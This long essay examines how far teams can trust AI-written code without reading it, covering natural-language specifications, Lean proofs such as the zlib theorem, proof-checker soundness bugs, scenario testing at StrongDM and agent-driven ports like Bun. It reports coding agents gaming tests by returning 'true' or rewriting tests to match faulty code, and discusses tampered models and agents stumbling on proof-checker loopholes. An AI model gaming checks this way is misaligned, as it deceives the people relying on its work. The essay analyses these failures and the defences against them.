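In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, answers Dijkstra directly. Brooker grants that prose is ambiguous, and traces a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, to the wording of a published description. But Brooker argues that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. For example, a customer asks for a daily average, and the programmer asks whether that means the mean or the median. This works because programmers bring common sense and keep the conversation going, and agents can now take part in it. Brooker considers each further round of correction, which critics see as a failure, to be the normal way to arrive at a specification.

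This is a fair account of how programs begin. But in the past, a programmer settled the remaining questions while writing the program in a formal language, and the code recorded the answers. If an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, the conversation covers only the questions that the agent raises and the mistakes that somebody notices. A report that uses the mean where the customer wanted the median will show a plausible number every day. Brooker concedes that a wrong answer may not be obvious. For programs in which exact answers matter, Brooker would go back to formal languages or have the machine restate the rules in a more structured form for a person to check. So Brooker and Gonzalez disagree less about what precision requires than about how many programs need it, since Brooker thinks most do not.

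A related reply is that agents fill the gaps with sensible defaults. Gonzalez denies that any agent can reliably supply clarity and detail missing from a document. For familiar software this is too strong. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) considers the request "build me a login page". It permits a huge range of programs, and the model picks a likely one, guided by the many login pages in its training data. More formally, as *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) describes it, a prompt and a model together define a probability distribution over programs. If $A$ is the set of programs that the person would accept, the request is detailed enough when

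$$\Pr(\text{program} \in A \mid \text{request}) \approx 1.$$

A request can be good enough even if it permits any number of bad programs, as long as the agent is very unlikely to write them. The probability of an acceptable program can be high for an ordinary login page. It falls when a requirement is unusual, such as contractors losing access on the day their contract ends, because nothing in the training data would lead the model to include that rule.

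Defaults can work better than an explicit rule. The vague request "Add photo sharing to my app" might have produced a delete button for moderators, since many photo apps have one, but the written rule about deletion excluded it. Still, a team that relies on defaults without reading the code won't know which defaults the code contains.

### What people learn by building

Much of this dispute assumes that somebody can finish the specification before the code exists. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued that specifying and implementing have to proceed together. Technological limits may force a change to the specification. For example, if programmers store a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed) in an array of fixed size, the stack can now become full. Implementation may also suggest a useful addition.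 Programmers who reuse a pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it handles wild cards, and decide to offer them to users.

If an agent picks the array without reporting it and nobody reads the code, users may find out about the limit by reaching it.

Symphony's history fits this account. In *Building Symphony*, its developer describes extracting the specification from a working implementation, then fixing gaps that appeared when Codex built Symphony in other languages. Some requirements were not obvious at the start, such as restarting an agent's conversation after a limited number of turns so that the agent does not get stuck forever. The basic idea, running an agent for every open task, fits in a sentence, but the developer says that sentence alone was not enough to produce usable software.

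Learning in this way takes much less effort with agents, provided that people write down what they learn. In *Specification based programming* (2026), Derek Jones proposes a cycle for doing so. A developer and an agent write some code, update the specification from their conversation, regenerate the program from it, test the result, then repeat. Jones supports programming by specification, but expects specifications to become large, complicated and badly organised, "just like source code". Jones also imagines people inventing restricted forms of English to reduce ambiguity, as they once invented programming languages.

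### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for software that is mostly separate decisions, such as tax rules, prices, permissions, message formats, and the order of steps in a procedure. If a country has forty tax rates with a dozen exceptions, somebody has to write down all of them, whatever the notation. A specification may be easier for an accountant to read than code, and it can give reasons for the rules, but it won't be much shorter and can even be longer. Another commenter in the Lobsters discussion had an agent build a prototype from a detailed specification, cleaned up the result, and found that the code was shorter than the specification.

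The view fails where the goal is easy to state but a good method is hard to find, as with sorting, compression and puzzle solving. Programming languages are a mixed case. According to a third commenter, the JavaScript specification is so detailed that researchers have derived working interpreters from it. Yet it leaves out how to reclaim unused memory, and it describes some collections of data as simple lists although a real implementation needs something faster. The commenter considers the specification simpler than a production engine such as V8, which runs JavaScript in Google Chrome.

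The argument also fails for familiar, low-stakes software, but for a different reason. The specification can stay short because many different programs would be acceptable. A team that wants an internal page for booking meeting rooms may not care about most of the details a full specification would settle.

Many programs combine all of these. In the photo app, shrinking an image to 1,024 pixels takes one line in the specification but much more code in the library that does it. The specification can leave the layout of the upload page to the agent. Someone has to decide who may delete a photo, and stating that rule takes about as many words in the specification as in the code.

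## The view that people should read a formal specification and let a machine check the proof

A formal specification can be more useful than the code even if it is just as long. An agent can write a mathematical proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a small program can check that proof. A person then only has to read the specification. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code. Nobody would need to look at the AI-written code, just as nobody looks at the machine code a compiler produces.

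Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for almost everyone. In 2009 seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to remove most of this work. He also thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because if the model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

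Leonardo de Moura, who designed the proof language Lean, adds a security argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* A formal specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code. If somebody has tampered with the model, as in Monperrus's version of Thompson's attack, the model cannot produce a valid proof for code that breaks the specification. A flaw that the specification permits would still get through. For example, the rule that only owners can delete their photos permits a delete function that also emails each deleted photo to the attacker.

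The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls the method "vericoding". He proposes that people have the most powerful neural networks write out what they have learned as verified programs, and run those programs instead of deploying the networks directly. He compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check.

### What the machine checks

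Many formal specifications have two parts. A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. If $P$ is the precondition, $Q$ the postcondition and $f$ the code, the agent has to prove that

$$\text{for every input } x, \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)).$$

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) uses the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition could be that the program returns the item's position, or reports that the item is missing if it isn't in the list. The proof doesn't cover unsorted lists, so whoever calls the search has to make sure the list is sorted first.

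Binary search also shows how easily an assumption goes unnoticed. People published informal proofs that it was correct, assuming that positions in the list could be numbers of any size. The proofs were valid under that assumption, but in many programming languages integers have a maximum. The sum of two large positions can exceed it, which caused programs to fail.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so a programmer can state such assumptions in the code itself. The ImperialViolet blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a small example from a program that decompresses Zstandard files. The program reads a block of data and takes its first byte. If the block were empty, a C program might do anything, and one in a newer language would typically stop with an error. In the Lean version, the programmer supplied a proof that the block cannot be empty. The reading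 function always returns exactly the number of bytes specified in the block's header, which is always one for this type of block.

Lean's kernel checks finished proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. De Moura says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely, and Tegmark says 300 lines of Python can check a proof. People still have to trust the kernel, the specification, and whatever translates and runs the program.

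### A slow program as the specification

A formal specification can be a slow program, like Panchekha's definition of the Fibonacci numbers. De Moura suggests using one that is obviously correct as the specification of a fast program. The person and the agent write the simple version together. The agent then writes the fast version and proves that

$$\text{for every input } x, \quad \text{fast}(x) = \text{slow}(x).$$

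Suppose the photo app has a page that lists the photos a user can delete. The slow version would go through every photo and keep the ones this user uploaded. The fast version would maintain an index of each user's photos and update it after every upload and deletion. Most of the bugs would probably be in the code that updates the index, and nobody would have to read that code if there were a proof that both versions always return the same list.

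Under this approach, precise specifications still turn into code, as Gonzalez says, but people read the easiest code available. This saves little reading for a tax table, because the simplest version of the program is the table itself. Like a Djinnlang specification, the slow program also fixes every output, including the order of the photos on the page.

### The zlib theorem

The most prominent example of an agent doing this work is a conversion of zlib, a C compression library used in many systems, to Lean. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude do the conversion with minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then proved its main properties. When de Moura described the project, Claude was still working on an optimised version and a proof that it matches the readable one.

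The main theorem covers any data smaller than one gibibyte ($2^{30}$ bytes, slightly over a billion). If somebody compresses the data at any compression level and decompresses the result, they get the original data back without an error. With $d$ for the data, $|d|$ for its size in bytes and $\ell$ for the level,

$$|d| < 2^{30} \Rightarrow \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell)) = \text{ok}(d).$$

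The limit comes from the proof, not from compression. Lean's logic requires functions that are certain to finish. A common shortcut is to give a function a fixed number of steps, known as fuel, and have it stop with an error when they run out. De Moura explains that Claude chose a size limit that was sufficient to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. The program may handle a two-gibibyte file correctly, but this theorem does not cover it.

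A later version, in a presentation by Lean's developers, replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size $m$ that the caller chooses:

$$|d| \le m \Rightarrow \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell),\, m) = \text{ok}(d).$$

The theorem now covers data of any size, provided the caller sets a high enough maximum. A maximum is also useful against attackers, who can send a tiny file that expands until it fills a computer's memory. But the theorem does not guarantee that the program stops at the maximum, and somebody would have to state and prove that separately.

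Neither version requires the compressed data to be smaller than the original. If compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, every file would come back intact and the original theorem would be true.

Adding a requirement that the output always be smaller would make the specification impossible to satisfy. As with descriptions of program texts, there are too few shorter files to give each file a different compressed form, so two files would share one and decompression could not recover both. A compressor that shrinks ordinary files must therefore leave some others the same size or make them longer. No simple formula defines which files are ordinary, so engineers measure compression on real files.

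The theorem also doesn't specify the file format, so it allows output that other programs can't read, like that of the do-nothing pair. Claude's run of the existing tests ruled out this kind of failure. The theorem doesn't cover compressed files from other sources either, including damaged files and files an attacker has crafted.

### What fuzzing found

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the Lean version of zlib. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up early on learning the code was verified, and then had Claude look for vulnerabilities. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 attack files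 modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

It found two bugs. One was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of its compressed contents, and the program reserved that much memory without comparing the number to the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first. No proof was wrong, because the specification didn't cover the archive reader and the Claude that wrote the library had proved nothing about it.

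The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap around to zero at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ it reserves

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

bytes, and then reads far more than that into the space. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. This bug is more worrying than the one in the archive reader, because more theorems about zlib would not have exposed it. A proof in Lean concerns an idealised program and takes for granted that the runtime carries it out correctly. The same flaw affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

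Claude found no memory errors in the compression code, which is a good result, but not all of the credit belongs to the theorems. Fuzzing mostly exposes crashes and memory errors, and memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors without a proof about the particular program. The contrast with C is still striking. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, the home page of the original C library, zlib, lists a buffer overflow with a 2026 identifier among its recent security fixes.

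The post compares its findings to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. In both cases, the proofs held up and the bugs were outside what they covered. A person who relies on a specification therefore also needs to know which parts of the program it covers.

### When the proof checker is wrong

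Kleppmann argues that the checker is itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one.

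According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean lets people define data types with parameters. In certain definitions that left a parameter unused, the kernel discarded the parameter before checking it, so a meaningless expression there could lead to a contradiction. Nanoda did check that parameter, but a week-old version failed to check a name inside one kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where the kernel did not check.

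Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that a given program is correct. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report, and nanoda's bug already had a fix. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), from six days earlier, describe another kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. People have found such flaws in many other proof systems, including Isabelle, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

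A flaw outside the kernel can also produce a false proof. Lean can settle some questions by compiling a program, running it and accepting the answer, which means people have to trust the compiler too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was used to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. People can catch this problem by having Lean list a proof's assumptions, where the reliance on compiled code appears.

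The main defence against flaws in a kernel is to run several independent checkers. If a false proof had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each of two checkers, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both. The Collatz case shows why that figure is too low: an attacker, or a model that tries many approaches, can look for two flaws that fit together. Some checkers are also less independent than they seem. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

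Developers have responded by building many more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 of them, counting variants, written in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and x86 assembly. In late November 2026, nine of the 36 accepted at least one of 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and the current version of nanoda rejected all 97. Extra checking is also becoming faster. The fastest checker needed about one minute of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, while the official kernel needed 34 minutes.

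A checker with a good score rejects known tricks but might still accept a new one. Mario Carneiro (2026) goes further in *Lean4Lean* by proving parts of a kernel correct, which has already exposed another bug.

In October 2025, Computer Things described flaws in provers as far rarer than every other reason for verified code to fail. That was fair when people wrote most proofs and had no reason to look for loopholes. An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might find a loophole by accident, and nobody would read the proof. A team that doesn't read proofs should use more than one checker and keep them up to date. Even so, Kumar's trick required sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors, whereas a malformed ZIP file was enough to trigger the bugs in zlib.

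### How much agents can prove

In November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a language that leaves much of the proving to an automatic solver. The success rate for proving an existing program correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Agents have since done much larger jobs. The models that Henniger and colleagues tested produced programs with complete proofs for all three specifications. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Theorems, unlike software requirements, don't change when customers ask for a new feature, but a proof of that size suggests that length alone is no longer the obstacle.

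ImperialViolet gives a better idea of what an ordinary programmer can get. Part of the Zstandard program builds a table for decoding symbols, and the format's published standard includes three sample tables for testing. Several models were able to prove a general theorem about the table in roughly 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. According to the theorem, whenever the function produces a table:

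- the table has the correct size;
- each symbol has the correct number of entries;
- every entry leads to a valid next entry;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next entry, exactly one of the symbol's entries leads there.

This specification covers every table the function could produce, while the tests covered three. But a function that never produced a table would also satisfy it, so the three samples are needed to rule that out. The models also had to rewrite part of the function to make it easier to reason about, and the finished program ran at a tenth the speed of the standard tool.

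Larger projects still involve people. According to Lean's developers, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. The verification took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new ideas. Microsoft engineers are rewriting the company's core cryptographic library in Rust and using a tool to translate the result into Lean for verification. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

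Each of these components has a precisely defined job. ImperialViolet warns that the effort of proof may grow too fast as systems get larger, and that a change to one strict type can force changes in everything that depends on it. The published successes do not show whether the effort would stay manageable in larger systems.

### Systems that nobody can specify

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help a team that has no precise specification to check its code against. Mike Dodds, who plans verification projects for clients of the company Galois, makes this objection in *Specifications Don't Exist*. Dodds believes that verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive but possible, since people have verified a compiler before. Dodds doesn't believe the same of a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is. Dodds argues that, outside a few fields,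 there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification at all.

Dodds finds that the most useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe a system with a clear boundary, have the agreement of its designers and users, and stay much the same as the system changes. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that interpret structured data) and small operating-system cores fit this description, and these are also the areas where verification has succeeded.

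PDF is a poor fit for formal specification, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so each reader tries to repair faulty documents in its own way. For most documents in one large collection, Dodds and colleagues could not tell whether the document was good or bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification with the association that maintains the standard, but the result didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

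PDF is a hard case for the view because a PDF reader is partly a parser, one of the kinds of program Dodds considers suitable for this approach. The obstacle was a lack of agreement among the people who make and use PDFs, which a better prover cannot fix. Dodds meets the same problem with clients. When asked if a system should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

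Other properties are hard to put into mathematics even when everyone agrees on them. Computer Things describes verified versions of leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given width. Most people want the results to line up on the screen. The proofs show only that the text has the right length by some way of counting characters, and the Lean version's output doesn't line up when the text contains a Hebrew letter with several accents. To prove that the results line up, somebody would have to define what it means for text to look aligned to a reader in every font.

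De Moura wants to extend proof layer by layer, starting with the software that other software relies on: cryptography, basic libraries, storage engines, the code that interprets web traffic and certificates, and compilers. Each verified component would be free for anyone to reuse. De Moura argues that components proved against shared specifications would also work together correctly, whereas today many bugs arise where components meet. The ZIP bug arose where two components meet, but it also shows that the guarantee holds only if both have proofs.

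This plan doesn't require a complete specification of anything as large as a browser. For the database engine SQLite, de Moura proposes proving that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data and that nobody can read a half-finished change. Jang, Tatlock and Lerner did something similar for a browser in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012). They wrote a small core that mediates between the rest of the browser and the user's data, and proved that tabs can't interfere with each other, cookies stay protected, and the address bar is reliable.

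Dodds could agree with de Moura on proving particular properties of almost any system, and gives the Rust compiler's guarantee against memory errors as an example of a simple, useful specification. But such a proof replaces reading the code only for the properties it covers. The photo app's team could prove that nobody can delete another user's photo, and would still need another way to check that the upload page works, that photos appear the right way up, and that staff can remove a photo of a stranger's passport.

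For most systems, Dodds wants new kinds of specification with the advantages of a test case. A test case covers only one situation, but it is useful immediately and takes little effort to write.

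## The view that tests and observed behaviour are enough

Some developers think that running a program and watching what it does gives enough evidence that it works. They think people can trust a program they have never read, much as they trust a calculator, if it has behaved well in enough realistic situations. They therefore consider a lasting specification document optional, and some think it does harm.

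### StrongDM's software factory

A three-person team at StrongDM has gone further than most. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, says in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that its product helps manage users' permissions across several connected services. He calls security software the last thing one would expect anybody to build from unreviewed code.

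The ban on handwritten code began as an experiment in July 2025, and the team didn't get far until it added tests. The agents then took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. The tests were also in the same codebase as the program, so an agent could rewrite a test to match faulty code.

The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios. A scenario describes, from start to finish, what a user does and what should happen, such as "Ana uploads a photo, Ben tries to delete it, and Ana still finds it there the next day." The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to the data that machine-learning researchers hold back during training to check that a model generalizes. The agents write code from a specification, run it through the scenarios and revise it until the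 results are good enough.

StrongDM's product depends on outside services, including Slack, Jira, Google Drive and Okta, which handles company logins. Thousands of test runs against the real services would exceed their usage limits and could look like an attack. The team therefore had agents build imitations of these services, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responded as the service would. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

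An agent that misread Slack's documentation could build the same mistake into the imitation and the product, and every scenario would pass. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, reduced this risk by requiring them to work with the popular libraries that developers use to connect to the real services. Those libraries provide independent evidence of how the services behave, but only for the features they use.

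McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy's account is evidence that a team can build software this way, but it includes no defect rates, so it is not evidence of how often the software fails.

### Satisfaction and its average

Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore measures what it calls satisfaction:

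$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{observed runs that likely satisfy the user}}{\text{all observed runs}}.$$

Suppose the photo app has 40 scenarios and the team runs each one 25 times. Every run succeeds in 39 of the scenarios, but in the other, Ben deletes Ana's photo in 5 of the 25 runs. Satisfaction is $995/1{,}000$, or 99.5%, although the app breaks the deletion rule in a fifth of that scenario's runs. If the team then adds 40 easy scenarios about captions and filters, and all of their runs succeed, satisfaction rises to $1{,}995/2{,}000$, or 99.75%, even though Ben can still delete Ana's photos.

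Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they happen. Majors (2026) writes in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* that people do not want "financial transactions that complete most of the time". A team could address this by checking the worst scenario as well as the average, and by naming outcomes that block a release if they happen even once. But somebody has to choose those outcomes, and listing what must never happen means writing invariants.

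A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. By the same calculation as for Di Santi's ten programs, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If users tried to delete 100,000 photos a day, about 300 of those attempts could give the wrong result. A hundred times as many runs would lower the limit to about 0.003%, so it helps to have cheap imitations of Slack to run them against. However, these limits apply only to situations like those in the scenarios.

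### A model as the judge

StrongDM often has a language model decide whether a run was satisfactory, because a fixed test can't cope with many different acceptable answers. The measured score then depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the program's. If $s$ is the true share of good runs, $a$ the share of bad runs that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of good runs that it rejects,

$$\text{measured satisfaction} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a.$$

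If 90% of runs are good, a judge that accepts half of the bad ones and rejects 2% of the good ones would rate 93.2% as good. The error probably grows as the work goes on, because the agents revise the code until the score is high, and the failures most likely to remain are the ones the judge misses.

The judge also needs to know what should have happened. When the app refuses to delete Ana's photo for Ben, he is a dissatisfied user. The refusal is right only because of a rule about ownership, which the judge has to find in the scenario or guess. The stranger in the passport picture isn't a user, and the person who uploaded the picture got what they wanted, so a judge could call every run satisfactory until somebody wrote a scenario in which the stranger complains.

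People can check the judge by scoring a sample of runs themselves. They can also plant a fault, for example by removing the ownership check, and see if satisfaction drops. This is a form of mutation testing, which means damaging a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

### Throwing the specification away

StrongDM gives its agents specifications. In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele also wants a specification before each change, but would delete most of it once the change ships. His "change brief" states the intended outcome, the parts of the system affected, the constraints that differ from today's, the open questions that need a person's judgement, and the acceptance criteria.

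His main reason is spec decay. After six months of spec-driven work, he says, a team may have a second system of requirements, designs and task lists beside the code, all weeks out of date. Long documents also take up an agent's limited working memory, and important rules get lost among stale ones. He cites Dexter Horthy's account of teams that reviewed plans of up to 1,000 lines and treated the code almost like compiler output. The code could still differ from the approved plan, and engineers then had to work out from the code what had been decided.

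Eisele would move each lasting fact to a place where a machine enforces it. A database constraint would ensure that every photo has an owner, an access policy would enforce the rule about deletion, and a load test with an alert would check a promise about speed. If one of these fails, somebody has to deal with it, but an outdated paragraph in a design folder can be ignored. He would keep a short written record only when the reason for a decision isn't captured anywhere else.

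Eisele also thinks that the running code is the best candidate for the specification, because users and other systems come to depend on what it does, including its mistakes. *What's in a codebase?* likewise calls the codebase "the most faithful spec of the product". But Eisele's method still includes a step for reading the code. A team that followed his advice on specifications and StrongDM's rule on review would have neither a written specification nor the code to consult, and would know only what its tests, policies and monitoring showed about the program.

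### Evidence from production

Majors, whose company Honeycomb makes tools for observing running software, thinks engineers have relied too much on reading code and too little on watching what it does for real users. She expects them to need more discipline because of AI. She denies telling anyone to abandon code review, but she thinks people are bad at repetitive checking and would rather they reviewed something other than lines of code.

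She borrows a thought experiment from Chad Fowler, who asks engineers to imagine deleting their entire implementation. The idea frightens them, Fowler says, because they don't know which behaviour is required, which failures are unacceptable, or which apparent bugs are deliberate fixes for forgotten cases. The code is precious only because that knowledge exists nowhere else. Honeycomb does something similar with its servers, automatically shutting down the oldest machine in one of its data systems every Tuesday. This keeps the company confident that it can rebuild any of that system's machines.

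Majors points to ways of recovering such knowledge from software, using techniques from operations and quality testing that record what a program does instead of what it should do. With capture and replay, a team records real requests and the program's responses, sends the same requests to a new version and compares the results. In the pricing example, the recording would have contained the shop's orders, which used the lower-case code "us-ca", and the replay would have shown the new version rejecting them, even though nobody had written a rule about capital letters.

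The recording covers only what happened while it was being made, so one made during a week in March may leave out everything the shop does at the end of the tax year. It also includes the old program's mistakes as correct behaviour. Majors herself says that the tools to regenerate whole programs safely do not exist yet, and that the idea depends on "what a spec is, or what a spec could be". She adds that anyone who has been through a painful database migration should be humble about turning users' expectations into something a machine can replay.

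### Two costs

How soon a team can stop reading code depends, according to Osmani, on the cost of checking work that nobody read and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss. A rough inequality combines the two. Let $r$ be the cost of reading a change, $c$ the cost of the checks that replace reading, $p$ the added chance of a failure, and $u$ the cost of undoing it. Skipping the reading pays when

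$$c + p\,u < r.$$

If reading a change costs $300, checking it costs $50, and relying on the checks instead of reading adds a one-in-a-hundred risk of failure, the team should stop reading as long as a failure costs less than $25,000 to undo. A crooked button on the upload page costs almost nothing to undo, but a leak of private photos can't be undone, so cheap checks don't help prevent one unless they are also nearly perfect.

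Automated checks are still far from perfect. Osmani cites an analysis by Anthropic, which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is a weak argument for going back to reading the code, though, since Osmani notes that most of the bugs had already got past careful people.

Teams have some control over how much harm a fault does. If the photo app keeps deleted photos for 30 days, users can recover any that a faulty delete function removes. If it erases them at once, the same fault can destroy them permanently. Releasing a new version to a few users first also limits the harm. Observed behaviour is therefore a reasonable basis for trust when a team can watch closely and reverse what goes wrong, but a poor one when a single failure could do serious harm that can't be undone.

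### Ports, where the old program is the oracle

In a port, developers rewrite a program in another language and try to keep its behaviour the same. Ports suit agents well because the existing application acts as the specification, as *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains. The newsletter adds that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner (2026) describes the checks in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of work.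 They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

People also did some of the checking. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read the resulting guide. He confirmed that the tests were running, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read much of the new code beside the old. He merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

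The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them. Sumner describes these four:

| The old program | The new program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a necessary step inside an assertion (a built-in check) in every build | Dropped the whole assertion from release builds | Live reloading broke in some projects |
| Ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text | Treated the byte as an error | Crash |
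| Had room for 8.4 million long file names | Had room for 270,272, because of a placeholder value | Crash in large projects |
| Processed colour codes before inserting package names | Processed them afterwards | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 errors came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Reading the versions side by side is a poor way to find such errors, so more reading might not have saved the project. The errors also show that a million checks can leave out a file-name limit that real projects exceed.

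Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's tests had missed many bugs in the old code, and asks why anyone should expect them to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed new code. Neither man is neutral, since Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, and Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the port. "Unreviewed" is too strong, but the regressions support Kelley's objection. But many of the old bugs were memory errors, which the Rust compiler rejects except in specially marked code, about 4% of Bun's total. The compiler therefore made up for a weakness in the tests. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, although some of those fixes were separate work after the port.

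Although the rewrite passed the tests, it still had no numbered release by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, as Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. The project's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July, though not all concerned the Rust code. Sumner had made clear that merging the code did not mean releasing it, and "barely anyone noticed" when Anthropic had already moved Claude Code to the new version in June.

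GitHub ported the software that runs its Copilot agent more gradually. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite would have been unaffordable before agents. The port produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 weeks. According to Engineer's Codex, the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so each new component was in use while the rest of the program was still old code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review among the checks, but no person read all of the new code (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). Working in stages reduced Osmani's second cost, because a fault would probably be in the latest component.

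The cleanest result comes from a smaller port. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who moved a JavaScript engine's parser and compiler from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines, in two weeks. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. There were no regressions. The old program served as the oracle and could provide the expected output for any input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose.

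A faithful port keeps the old program's faults. If agents ported the photo app perfectly, every comparison with the old version would succeed, and the staff still couldn't remove the passport picture. Eisele therefore wants people to first sort the old behaviour into rules to preserve, oddities to investigate, and defects to drop. The team also can't check new features by comparing them with the old program, because it doesn't have them.

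### A specification in another form

StrongDM's method still relies on specifications, even though nobody reads the code. McCarthy summarises the method as agents driven by "specs + scenarios". When the team released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its system, it published three text files describing the software in detail and no code. Scenarios are also specifications, written as examples, and McCarthy wants them to be easy to understand.

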